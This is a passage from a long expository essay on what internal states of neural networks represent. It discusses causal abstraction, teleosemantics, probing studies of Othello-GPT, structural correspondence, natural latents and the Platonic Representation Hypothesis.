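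However, a second algorithm fits the network even better. It replaces B₂ with a variable that means "the same expression, or a smile with a smirk". Its IIA is 100%, and on this reading the state is never wrong. This is the "oak or maple" problem from the list of tests. By Geiger, Harding and Icard's definition, the network strictly speaking implements the second algorithm, not the first. They conclude that misrepresentation seems possible only if we can sometimes prefer a less accurate abstraction to a more accurate one.

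They suggest two reasons for doing so. The larger system containing the network may treat the network's answer about the smirk as an error and tend to correct it, pulling the network towards the first algorithm as an ideal. The first algorithm is also simpler, and simpler algorithms may predict better in general.

Both reasons are sensible, but neither comes from the causal facts inside the network. Training on labels corrects a network only until training ends. Simplicity depends on our vocabulary, since a language with one word covering both smiles and smirks would make the second algorithm just as short. The theory therefore needs background knowledge to pass the test of allowing error.

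Once we have chosen the first algorithm, though, we can learn more about an error by swapping states than from labels, which show only that the output is wrong. If we replace the state for B₂ with one computed from two clearly different faces, and the answer becomes right, the mistake was probably in comparing the faces, not in the last step.

### Where the first meanings come from

The account assumes that the inputs and outputs already mean something. Geiger, Harding and Icard openly take this meaning as given to keep the discussion simple, and set aside the "thorny and important questions" about where it comes from. In earlier work on alignment search, Geiger and colleagues treated the matter as settled by how people use and train the network. This is usually true in practice, but use and training are also background knowledge.

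Causal abstraction can extend the meanings of a network's inputs and outputs to its internal states, but it can't supply those initial meanings. The recipe for inheritance finds the meaning of h₃ and h₄ by running the algorithm on the same input as the network, which we can do only if we know which algorithm input corresponds to which network input. In the same network, the state (0, 0) means "the same expression" if the third and fourth inputs are faces and "the same direction" if they are arrows. Every swap has the same result in both cases, and the IIA is 100%.

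A state's role alone doesn't fix its content, even for sameness, which might seem to be the best example for philosophers who hold that content is nothing more than role. The roles of h₃ and h₄ are the same whether 1 means "smiling" or "frowning", as long as it means the same thing for both faces. But suppose 1 means "smiling" for the third object and "frowning" for the fourth. The state (0, 0) then means "different expressions". If we also exchange "yes" and "no" at the output, the network solves the task as well as before, with the same weights and the same IIA.

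A better reply is to extend the causal model to include the world outside the network. *Causal Abstraction* contains such a model, although its purpose is to estimate how real-world concepts affect a network's predictions. The network predicts a rating from one to five stars from the text of a restaurant review. The causal model includes the network's units and the food, service, noise and ambiance of the actual restaurant, each of which can be good, bad or unknown. These four affect the text of the review, the text affects the hidden units, and the hidden units affect the rating.

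Suppose that better food, with everything else unchanged, puts some hidden units into a new state, and that copying this state into another run raises the rating as better food would. The state is then an effect of the food and a cause of the rating. The food is not a symbol and needs no interpretation, so the chain of symbols that get their meaning from other symbols can end there. Swapping the labels "food" and "service" is also no longer harmless, because it would make a false claim about how the review changes when the food improves.

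This reply is strong but, like the earlier one about the camera, it helps only someone who knows how the inputs were produced. It also doesn't settle which cause the hidden state represents. Good food pleases the customer, who then writes approving words, and all three come before the hidden state in the same causal chain. When a customer praises a terrible meal out of kindness, the state is wrong if it represents the quality of the food, but right if it represents the words.

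## Meaning as information that the system uses

The kind review of a terrible meal is a new version of a puzzle that philosophers of mind have argued about since the 1980s, mostly using animals as examples. The puzzle is which of its causes a state represents. Many of these philosophers hold that a state can represent only what it carries information about, and that which of those things it represents depends on how the system came to use the information.

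### Information and its two problems

Smoke carries information about fire because the two reliably occur together. In 1981 the philosopher Fred Dretske built a theory of meaning on relations of this kind. Claude Shannon's mathematics gives us a way to measure them. If Z is a property and h is a state of a network, the information that h carries about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is our uncertainty about Z, in bits, and H(Z | h) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know h.

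Suppose that half the photographs in a set show oaks and half show maples. A hidden unit switches on for every oak and for the one maple in ten that is badly lit. Before we look at the unit, our uncertainty about whether a tree is an oak is 1 bit. Afterwards it is about 0.24 bits on average, so the unit carries about 0.76 bits of information.

But the unit carries more information about whether a photograph shows an "oak or badly lit maple". This is true of 55% of the photographs, so our uncertainty about it is 0.99 bits, and the unit removes all of it. If a state meant whatever it carried the most information about, this unit would mean "oak or badly lit maple" and could never be wrong. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) gives a version in which poor lighting makes a horse trigger the brain state that dogs normally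 trigger. A theory of meaning has to explain why that state represents dogs and not "dogs, or horses in poor light".

The other problem is that measuring information can't establish that the unit represents the tree rather than the pixels. The tree reflects light onto a sensor, the sensor produces pixels, and the pixels determine what the unit does. Information can only be lost along such a chain, so the unit never carries more information about the tree than about the pixels.

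Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, describe both problems in brains. Some cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch next to a dark one. Such a cell could represent an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects or part of a texture, and it carries information about all three. They also consider someone who reaches left for things on the right because they are wearing glasses that flip the image. This person's visual system carries as much information about where things are as anyone else's, so the amount of information can't explain what has gone wrong.

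### Function and training

In 1984 Ruth Millikan proposed that a state's content depends on its function, and that its function depends on its history. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because of the pumping, so pumping is the function. Similarly, a frog might have a state that responds to flies and to small black pellets. If the frog's ancestors survived because this state led them to flies, it represents flies, and when a pellet triggers it, it mistakenly represents the pellet as a fly. David Papineau and Karen Neander developed related theories, and all of these are called teleosemantics.

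Nicholas Shea's version (2018) allows functions to come from learning and design as well as evolution. In Harding's summary (*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, 2023), a state must correlate with a condition to represent it, and the correlation must help explain how the system performs a task. The task must be one that the system performs robustly because selection or learning has stabilised it.

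For a network, training is the obvious counterpart of selection. Training strengthened the connections from the tree unit because they helped the network to label oaks as oaks. Switching on for a badly lit maple never helped. The unit's function is therefore to indicate oaks, and it misrepresents the maple. (Not everyone would agree. Harding notes that followers of one of Neander's theories usually deny that a state misrepresents when the environment is at fault, as bad light might be.)

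This solves the disjunction problem only to the extent that the training data separate the candidate meanings. Suppose every oak in the training photographs had lobed leaves and no other tree did. Training then rewarded the unit equally for tracking oaks and for tracking lobed leaves, so its function doesn't distinguish between them.

The labels are also a problem. Pellets leave a frog hungry however they are labelled, but a network's training error depends only on whether its outputs match the labels. If a labeller mistook a maple for an oak because the two looked alike, training rewarded the network for making the same mistake. Strictly speaking, the function seems to be to predict the labeller's answer. The same reasoning applies to the restaurant case if we suppose that the network learned from the customers' own star ratings. Kind customers probably gave bad meals good ratings, so training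 rewarded the state for tracking the customer's verdict. The state is then correct, because it represents that verdict rather than the quality of the food.

Functions are harder to identify in language models because developers first train the models to predict text and then adjust them with different objectives. Harding also thinks it is unclear whether what a model learns from a single prompt should count towards its functions.

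### Same weights, different histories

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and assembling, by chance, a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person. This Swampman walks and talks like the original, but Millikan's teleosemantics has the odd consequence that his internal states don't represent anything, because neither evolution nor learning has shaped them. According to Landau and Keren, Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but holds that they can acquire it once he interacts with his surroundings, learns from feedback and develops stable patterns of success.

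Suppose three copies of the small network that compares two pairs of objects have exactly the same weights. One got its weights from training on faces, another from training on arrows, and the third from a random number generator that happened to produce them. Experiments that swap states would give the same results in all three. Yet according to teleosemantics, the state that marks a matching pair means "the same expression" in the first network, "the same direction" in the second, and nothing in the third. If this is right, nobody could work out the meanings from the weights alone, even with unlimited computing power. They would also need the training records.

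Shea's reply helps the random network less than it helps Swampman, because a network with fixed weights doesn't learn from feedback. It could acquire a function only if people kept using it because it worked. Harding observes that models do undergo this kind of selection, since the less successful ones quickly fall out of use. A copy of a trained network, by contrast, probably inherits the original's functions, since people copy it because the original performed well.

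The three networks can have different meanings even though they will behave identically on every future input, because a meaning is also supposed to determine what counts as an error, and that depends on the network's history. The same output might be a mistake about two faces but correct about two arrows.

### Turning the theory into a test

Researchers who look for meanings inside networks often say they are looking for "features". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that this word sometimes refers to the vehicle, such as a neuron or a direction in activation space, and sometimes to the content, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge.

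Harding proposes a way to test whether a particular vehicle has a particular content. We cut the network at some layer. The part before the cut turns an input s into a vector of activations, h(s), and the part after it turns h(s) into an output. To test whether these activations represent a property Z, such as a word's part of speech, we check three things:

1. **Information.** We train a probe to predict Z from h(s) and test it on new inputs. On average, the probe's loss can't be lower than H(Z | h), so a low loss shows that the activations carry a lot of information about Z. For example, the best possible probe on the tree unit has a loss of 0.24 bits, which shows that the unit carries at least 1 − 0.24 = 0.76 bits.
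2. **Use.** We edit h(s) so that probes for Z become less certain, while probes for other properties give the same answers as before. If the network uses the information, its output should get worse in the way we would expect.
3. **Misrepresentation.** We take an input that the network gets wrong and edit h(s) so that probes for Z give the true answer. If the state was misrepresenting Z, the output should improve.

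The words "in the way we would expect" are important. Suppose a model is completing "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If we remove information about whether the subject is singular, the probabilities should move towards 50% each. If it instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, we have removed something else.

To illustrate the last test, Harding imagines that BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher suspects this is because BERT represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, pushing the state towards "noun" should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

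These tests are idealised. The rest of the network doesn't contain our probe, and we don't know how it reads the activations. Harding therefore requires each edit to have the right effect on every plausible probe. To count as plausible, a probe might have to be linear and no larger than necessary. Nobody can train every such probe or hold every other property fixed, so the evidence can be stronger or weaker but is never conclusive. Researchers also need controls to rule out that a probe has learned the property itself instead of finding it in the activations.

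*Representation in large language models* (2025) has an almost identical condition on information but disagrees with Harding on two other points. Her criteria apply only to a particular task, which makes claims about representation less general. The paper also drops the requirement of misrepresentation, arguing that representing or misrepresenting something doesn't explain a success or failure on its own. That requirement may be unnecessary for deciding whether a state represents anything, but errors are especially useful for deciding what it represents, because they are often the only cases that distinguish two candidate contents.

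### Othello-GPT

The board game Othello is a good test case. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each move was a single token naming a square, and the model learned to predict the next one. The researchers never gave it the rules, the layout of the board or the positions of the discs. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. They also trained a version without any of the games that begin with a particular opening move, which removed a quarter of all possible games. This version's error rate was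 still only 0.02%, so the model can't simply have memorised sequences.

They then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only add up weighted activations, were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than about 27% on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer had an error rate as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

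To test whether the network used this information, they adjusted its activations until the probe reported a different state for one square. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as errors both the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, where the adjustment reduced the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06.

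These results fit Harding's first two criteria well. A good test of the third would start from the network's mistakes. Li and colleagues trained another version on championship games, and its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time. Among these errors, researchers could look for cases where the probe decodes the board incorrectly, correct the board in the activations, and check whether the illegal prediction goes away.

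### "Black" or "mine"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, took the same network and changed the question. They asked whether each disc belonged to the player whose turn it was. These are the best accuracies they report for any layer:

| Probe | Possible answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
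| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The difference makes sense if the network stores "mine" and "yours". Black plays the odd-numbered moves, so a disc is black if it is "mine" on an odd move or "yours" on an even one. "Black" is therefore the XNOR of "mine" and "odd move", and no weighted sum can compute XNOR. A linear probe could still recognise empty squares, which make up about 53% of all squares. If it did no better than chance on the colour of the rest, its overall accuracy would be about 53 + 47/2 ≈ 76%, close to the actual 75%.

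Nanda and colleagues also found a much simpler way to change the board. To turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, they added a fixed vector to the activations in each layer. This gave an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the change. Erasing a disc in the same way gave an average of 0.02.

Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between "black or white" and "mine or yours", so the two descriptions carry the same information. A single edit can't distinguish them either, because on Black's turn, changing "yours" to "mine" is the same as changing white to black. The evidence for "mine" is that the same vector works on every move, whereas a vector for "black" would have to reverse direction each turn. Some of the network's attention heads also attend only to the player's own moves, or only to the opponent's. Baker and colleagues distinguish between carrying information,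 carrying useful information, carrying it in a usable format, and being used. "Black or white" is useful information about an Othello board, but this network doesn't seem to store it in a format that its later layers could easily use.

The original researchers had concluded that the network's representation of the board seemed to be essentially nonlinear. But they were looking for a property that people use to describe the board, and the network organises the same facts differently. A probe may therefore perform poorly only because it tests for the wrong property.

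The probes also don't establish that the states are about a board. A computer generated the 20 million games, so there were never any discs. The states could represent discs, an abstract position in a game, or a summary of the moves so far that determines which moves are legal. These three agree in every possible game, so no probe or edit could distinguish them, and the choice among them doesn't matter for predicting moves.

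It matters that the network may not always rely on the board. From about the middle of the game, it often gets the legal moves right in an earlier layer than it gets the complete board right. Nanda and colleagues suggest that a simpler rule may be enough when few squares are empty. Editing the board still worked in these late positions, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the network seems to have more than one way of finding legal moves.

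The basic finding extends beyond one small network. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports tests of seven language models, including Mistral and Qwen2.5. Yuan and Søgaard concluded that all seven learn the layout of the board.

### Meaning as whatever can be recovered

Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, turn reading information out of a state into a definition of what it represents. Let π be any procedure that takes a network's features h and returns a signal s. Then

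h represents s if and only if π(h) = s.

The definition does not depend on what caused h. To allow for error, it includes a reference map that gives the true signal for each input. A state misrepresents if the readout disagrees with the reference map. The readout must be right for at least two inputs whose true signals differ, which excludes trivial readouts that always give the same answer. If someone sees a rope and says "snake", their report is the readout, and their brain state misrepresents the rope. The definition also covers dreams, since a sleeping person's brain state can represent a dog when no dog caused it.

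The researchers added noise to the features of image networks and then searched for the picture whose features best matched the noisy ones. They measured changes by correlation distance (1 minus the correlation). In the lower and middle layers of the image classifier VGG19, they could recover a picture to within a distance of 0.1 even after the noise had moved its features by 0.7. So a picture corresponds to a large region of possible states rather than a single point, which is useful to know when looking for vehicles.

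As a theory of meaning, though, this makes what a state represents depend mostly on π and the reference map, both of which the researcher supplies. If one readout of a state gives the species of a tree and another gives the shape of its leaves, the state represents both. Under teleosemantics, the state's meaning would depend on which of the two the rest of the network uses. Onoo and colleagues deliberately allow any readout, even one unrelated to behaviour.

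### Networks that have only seen text

A transcript of an Othello game determines everything about the game, but a text about oaks refers to things outside the text. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could get their meaning from anything except more symbols. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask the same question about the vectors in a language model. They argue that these vectors can be about the world, independently of any meaning people read into them.

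They distinguish five kinds of grounding and think only referential grounding, which connects a representation to a thing in the world, can solve the problem. The other four connect a representation to sensory or motor states, to other words, to what other speakers mean, or to a body of knowledge. In their view, a state has referential grounding if it stands in the right causal and informational relation to the thing, and if a history of selection has given it the function of carrying that information. They hold that language models can meet both conditions without a camera or a body.

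The first condition is fairly easy to accept. People look at oaks and write about them, so the patterns in text depend partly on oaks. The second is harder, because training on text rewards a model for predicting the next word, whether or not the text is true. After "the oak is a kind of", a model does best by predicting whatever the writer wrote, even if the writer thought oaks were conifers. Harding says that Coelho Mollo and Millière rely on later stages of training, which they think encourage models to perform tasks that involve the world. For example, if people reward a model for correctly saying which trees bear acorns, its success depends on trees and not only on texts. This seems right, although people can reward only what they believe to be true, so the problem with labels returns. Feedback from running a program the model wrote depends less on anyone's beliefs.

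Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that only referential grounding is relevant but argues that the problem remains unsolved. Other researchers suggest that a state gets its meaning from its role among the network's other states. Harding points out that such a role might be enough for linguistic properties, like being a noun. To explain how states refer to things in the world, the theory would have to extend the role beyond the network or add a separate account of reference.

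### What function takes for granted

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, raises a different difficulty: teleosemantics explains what a state represents if other parts of the system already use it as a guide to the world, but not how a system first comes to use any state in this way. Wu grants that natural selection doesn't presuppose any content, but argues that selection can give a state content only within an organisation that uses it in the right way, which is what needed explaining. Wu thinks Dretske's account of how a mere indicator becomes a representation while an animal is learning runs into the same difficulty.

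Training may look like a counterexample, because it starts from random weights, which represent nothing, and early and late layers change together until the late ones depend on what the early ones detect. Wu accepts that this produces statistical encodings, which are states that compress regularities in the data. The question is whether they are also representations in a fuller sense. That would require the system to respond to what a state is about, and its own organisation, not just an outside observer, to register when the state is wrong.

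Othello-GPT doesn't seem to meet the last requirement. After training, nothing in the network registers that a move was illegal. During training, a procedure outside the network compared its predictions with the data. But this standard is probably stricter than an engineer needs. Someone who wants to know whether a safety monitor will miss a dangerous request can use the monitor's job to define what counts as an error. Harding's method is similar, because she stipulates the task and deliberately sets the grounding problem aside. In both cases, the content we find is relative to a task that somebody chose.

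## Meaning as structure shared with the world or with other models

According to structural theories of meaning, the states of a brain or a network represent things because relations among the states mirror relations among the things. An underground map represents stations in the same way. Nothing about a single dot makes it stand for a particular station, but the order of the dots along each line matches the order of the stations. Theories of information and function, by contrast, mostly explain the meaning of each state separately, by the thing it indicates.

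The philosophers Robert Cummins, Gerard O'Brien, Jon Opie and Nicholas Shea have all developed theories of this kind. These theories are based on structural correspondence, a pairing f of states with things that preserves relations. If a relation R holds between states a and b, then a relation S, which may differ from R, holds between f(a) and f(b). Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, gives the example of place cells in a rat's brain. Each cell is most active when the rat is in a certain place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to excite each other strongly. Strong excitation between cells therefore corresponds to closeness between places. In some models of route planning, the rat uses these connections to find a short path before it moves.

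Structural theories also give a natural account of error. A map with two stations in the wrong order is wrong about those two and right about the rest. Cummins adds that error can also come from applying a good structure to the wrong target, as when a visitor uses a map of York to get around Leeds.

### Newman's objection

Bertrand Russell claimed that we know only the structure of the physical world. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman objected that if a collection contains enough things, there are relations among them that have any structure we like.

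Suppose three states of a network have activations of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and we pair them, in order, with trees that are 5, 9 and 14 metres tall. The relation "has a higher activation than" then mirrors "is taller than". We could instead pair the states, in order, with a teaspoon, a piano and a passport, and define "outranks" by listing the pairs it holds for: the piano outranks the teaspoon, and the passport outranks both. The three states mirror this relation just as well.

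The trick always works, because for any one-to-one pairing f of the states with a set of the same size, we can define S to hold between f(a) and f(b) exactly when R holds between a and b. The pairing then preserves structure by definition. So if we claim just that some relation among the trees has the same structure as the activations, we have said only that there are at least three trees. Putnam's reshuffling of names relies on the same freedom to define relations to fit the pairing.

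The obvious reply is to restrict which relations count. "Taller than" describes a physical difference between trees, whereas "outranks" is just a list. If only "taller than" counts, just one of the six ways to pair three states with three trees preserves the structure. But someone has to decide which relations to allow. If "shorter than" counts too, a second pairing works, and "older than" might add a third. Symmetrical structures allow several pairings even when we fix the relation. If twelve hues were evenly spaced around a circle and twelve states formed a matching circle, 24 pairings would preserve which hues are neighbours, because we could start at any hue and go round in either direction. Real colours are less symmetrical, which excludes some of these pairings.

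We can also fix the pairing before we compare structures. In 2021, Abdou and colleagues paired three language models' activations for colour words with the corresponding colours in a standard colour space, so the activations for "violet" were paired with violet. They then checked whether similar colours had similar activations, and found a modest but statistically significant match. Newman's objection doesn't affect this result, because most other pairings of words with colours would have failed. But the pairing came from English, so the shared structure didn't connect the activations to the colours.

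### Correspondences that the system uses

Most structural theorists now add that the system must exploit the correspondence. Williams follows Shea in dividing this condition into two parts.

First, the system's processing has to be sensitive to the relation among its states. Neurons might differ in hue, and their hues might happen to mirror something in the environment, but no process in the brain responds to a neuron's hue. Second, the correspondence has to help explain why the system succeeds. Distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain might, by chance, mirror distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the frog's brain is sensitive to the distances between its patterns, the asteroids don't help explain how the frog catches flies. This example also shows why a restriction to natural relations isn't enough, since distance is a natural relation.

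Language models make the second condition hard to apply. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands. It learns the statistical patterns in the messages so well that it can take over one side of the conversation, but it has never encountered a coconut and cannot connect the word "coconut" to the object. Bender and Koller think a model trained only on text is in the same position.

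Anders Søgaard and *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) both use structural correspondence to answer them. The paper cites evidence that simple linear maps can align vectors learned from text alone with vectors learned from images alone, and concludes that text contains enough relational structure to approximate sensory grounding.

Williams thinks this kind of inference is too quick. People use "turquoise" and "navy" in ways that reflect how the colours are related, so the statistics of colour words mirror the relations between the colours. A network might use only its correspondence with the word statistics, and its correspondence with the colours would then be a side effect.

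Some evidence supports the first condition. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that when some language models name the capital of Poland, certain layers add a particular vector that changes the likely output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector while the model was processing "China" tended to produce "Beijing". Adding the vector had no effect in 37% of cases, but the rest suggest that the later layers respond to a relation between vectors and not just to each vector separately.

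The second condition depends on what counts as success. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków, but most people kept writing "Warsaw". A model that answers "Warsaw" would be wrong if its task is to name capitals but right if its task is to predict text. Like Coelho Mollo and Millière, Williams uses the model's training to decide which task applies. But this doesn't settle which structure the model uses, because even a model trained only to predict text could do so by first working out the facts.

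He therefore proposes an experiment. Writers may mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, so the structure of word use would differ from the structure of countries and capitals. Researchers could push a model's activations towards one structure or the other and see which change improves its performance more. Chen and colleagues (2023) did roughly half of this experiment. They moved activations for city names towards or away from the values that a probe associated with the city's true latitude and longitude. Moving them away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, and moving them closer helped slightly. But they didn't test the structure of word use. They also scored the models against true answers rather than probable ones, although the models were trained only to predict text. The evidence is therefore still compatible with either structure.

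### Natural latents

We can also compare a network with another model instead of with the world. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent's internal variables can be translated into another's. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a probabilistic model of the same observations. Their models make identical predictions but may use different latents, which are variables that appear in a model but not in the observations, such as the temperature of a gas or the bias of a coin.

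Suppose the observations are two photographs, X₁ and X₂, of the same tree, which is either an oak or a maple. The photographer took them on different days, so the light and the angle vary independently. A latent Λ is a natural latent over X₁ and X₂ if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** The observations are independent given Λ, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy.** We can work out Λ from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone, so H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0.

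The tree's species meets both conditions if each photograph is clear enough to identify it. We can work out the species from either photograph, and once we know it, the first photograph gives us no more information about the second. The light in the first photograph fails the redundancy condition because we can't work it out from the second.

This helps with two problems that information alone couldn't solve. "Oak, or maple that is badly lit in the first photograph" is not a natural latent, because the second photograph doesn't reveal how the first was lit. The individual pixels of the first photograph aren't natural latents either, so we have a reason to prefer the tree to the pixels. But the solution depends on how the observations vary. If the same bad light affected both photographs, a latent would have to include the light to satisfy mediation.

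### The translation theorem

Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ and whose latents both satisfy mediation. They prove that Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

1. Alice's latent Λ_A is redundant, so there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that Λ_A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).
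2. Fix a value of Bob's latent, Λ_B. Given this value, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too.
3. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither of them varies.
4. So each value of Λ_B leaves only one possible value of Λ_A, which means that Λ_A is a function of Λ_B.

For the other direction, Bob could use the whole first photograph as his latent, because X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent given X₁. He could also use the second. A guarantee that covers both choices requires Alice's latent to be a function of each photograph alone, which is the redundancy condition.

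If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each latent determines the other, so the latents can differ only in how their values are labeled. Alice might write 1 for "oak" where Bob writes 0. Since they see the same photographs, they can match the labels by checking which values occur together. The photographs therefore provide a way to fix the translation between the agents, which we lacked when we tried to choose between AND and OR for the threshold unit.

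However, the theorem guarantees only that a function exists. If Bob's latent is the whole first photograph, translating it into Alice's terms means recognising the species of a tree from its picture, which is the problem image classifiers have to solve. By Aaronson's standard for computations, most of the computation would then happen in the translation.

### A biased coin

Exact natural latents are rare in practice, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. Let Λ be a latent that satisfies mediation with an error of ε_med bits, and let Λ′ be a variable that we can recover from either of two observations with an error of at most ε_red bits. Then

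H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

Their example is a coin that might have any bias between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Carol flips it 1,000 times, records which side came up more often, and then flips it 1,000 more times. X₁ and X₂ are the two batches, Λ is the bias, and Λ′ is the majority in the first batch. Before she flips the coin, Λ′ has an entropy of 1 bit.

The flips are independent given the bias, so ε_med is 0. Carol can read Λ′ from the first batch exactly. She can also guess it from the second batch, because the two majorities usually agree. They are likely to disagree only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which happens about 6% of the time, and on average she remains uncertain by 0.058 bits. The theorem therefore gives

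H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits

So anyone whose model contains the bias can nearly always work out Carol's majority. The bound is loose, since a direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits. Translation in the other direction fails, because "mostly heads" doesn't distinguish a bias of 0.6 from one of 0.9. The majority is redundant but isn't a natural latent, since the two batches still depend on each other even when we know the majority.

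### From translation to words

In *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, Wentworth and Lorell apply this mathematics to language. They start from the fact that children learn many words from a handful of examples. There are so many ways to sort million-bit pictures into yes and no that picking one would take 2^1,000,000 bits of information, so children must consider only a tiny fraction of them. Speakers also have to understand words in roughly the same way, so the candidate meanings should be variables that different minds can translate. Wentworth and Lorell call this project interoperable semantics and propose natural latents as candidates. A child who has already sorted the things around her into clusters that don't overlap needs about one example to learn which cluster a word names.

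Wentworth and Lorell tried this on a classic dataset of about 150 irises, each described by four measurements. They ran the same clustering program twice from different starting points, treating the runs as Alice and Bob. The theory predicted that one run's cluster labels would leave at most 0.366 bits of uncertainty about the other's, or 0.444 bits in the opposite direction. The actual figure was 0.222 bits both ways, compared with a total entropy of about 1.57 bits, so the labels largely translated. But the program assumes that the measurements are independent within each cluster, so the mediation error was 0 by design. The bounds also ignored slight differences between the two runs' predictions about new flowers, because they don't yet know how to allow for approximate agreement.

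That gap matters for neural networks, since two networks are unlikely to make exactly the same predictions. The theorem also assumes that both agents divide their observations into the same parts. Wentworth is willing to assume that agents share a notion of which things are near each other in space and time, but this is again background knowledge. Each agent's latent must also explain all the dependence between the parts, and a classifier with no model of its inputs may have no such latent. *Natural Latents* doesn't test any of these assumptions on a trained network.

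A useful natural latent may not exist either. Take two sensors that each output 0 or 1 equally often and agree 90% of the time. No variable that we can recover exactly from each sensor alone explains their agreement. The first sensor's own output trivially satisfies mediation, but we are still 0.47 bits uncertain about it after reading the second sensor.

### The convergence hypothesis

Wentworth and Lorell expect many kinds of system to use natural latents where these exist. A system that has to predict one part of the world from another through a narrow channel should tend to keep the smallest variable sufficient for the prediction, and a natural latent is the smallest. This argument is informal, but they cite evidence that separately trained networks develop similar representations.

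The best-known evidence comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, in which Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) reported that larger vision models and language models measure the distances between data points in increasingly similar ways. They proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compared to Plato's ideal forms.

Their main test used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. A vision model turned each picture into a vector, and a language model turned each caption into one. For each picture, they found the ten nearest pictures in the vision model and the ten captions nearest to its own in the language model, then counted how many items appeared in both lists. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average fraction of the ten that the lists share. Unrelated models would score about 10/1,023, or roughly 0.01.

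The test doesn't require the two models' axes to correspond. It fixes the pairing and the relation in advance, so Newman's trick can't produce a high score, but such scores can still mislead in other ways.

### What survives correction

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some measures of similarity rise with model size even when the representations being compared are unrelated. One of these is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities among all the pictures with the similarities among all the captions. Even for two sets of random, unrelated vectors, CKA grows with the ratio of dimensions to samples. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances to score highly by luck.

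To correct for both effects, they shuffled the captions so that each picture had the wrong one, recomputed the best score many times, and took a high value from these shuffled results as a threshold τ. If the largest possible score is 1, the corrected version of a score s is

max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

For example, a score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 becomes 0.10/0.80 = 0.125.

Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after correction, while the correlation for nearest neighbours stayed close to 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models are converging on which items are near each other, but not on the distances between them or the overall arrangement. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

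You, Jang and colleagues (2026) replied in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that this comparison mixes up two differences. Nearest-neighbour measures are local and ignore exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The researchers therefore added a global measure that ignores exact distances. It links all the items into a single tree of the smallest total length for each model and counts the links that two models share. Agreement on the tree also tended to rise with the models' ability. When they also required the lengths of the shared links or the distances to shared neighbours to match, agreement weakened and the trend flattened.

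These results seemed to extend convergence to the global arrangement, but Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that the tree measure adds little. A shortest tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of those the models shared. They also found that the correction for CKA can remove a real trend, because it subtracts the chance level of a best match over many layers, which can itself grow with the size of the model. For one family of language models, the correction changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, the trend stayed positive. Whether models converge globally is still an open question.

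They argue that these studies apply tests of different strength. Suppose one model places three items at distances 1, 2 and 3 from a picture, and another places the same items at 1, 4 and 9. Both models rank the items in the same order, but they differ in how much closer one item is than another. This would count as convergence in a study of neighbours but might not in a study of distances.

### Coarse agreement

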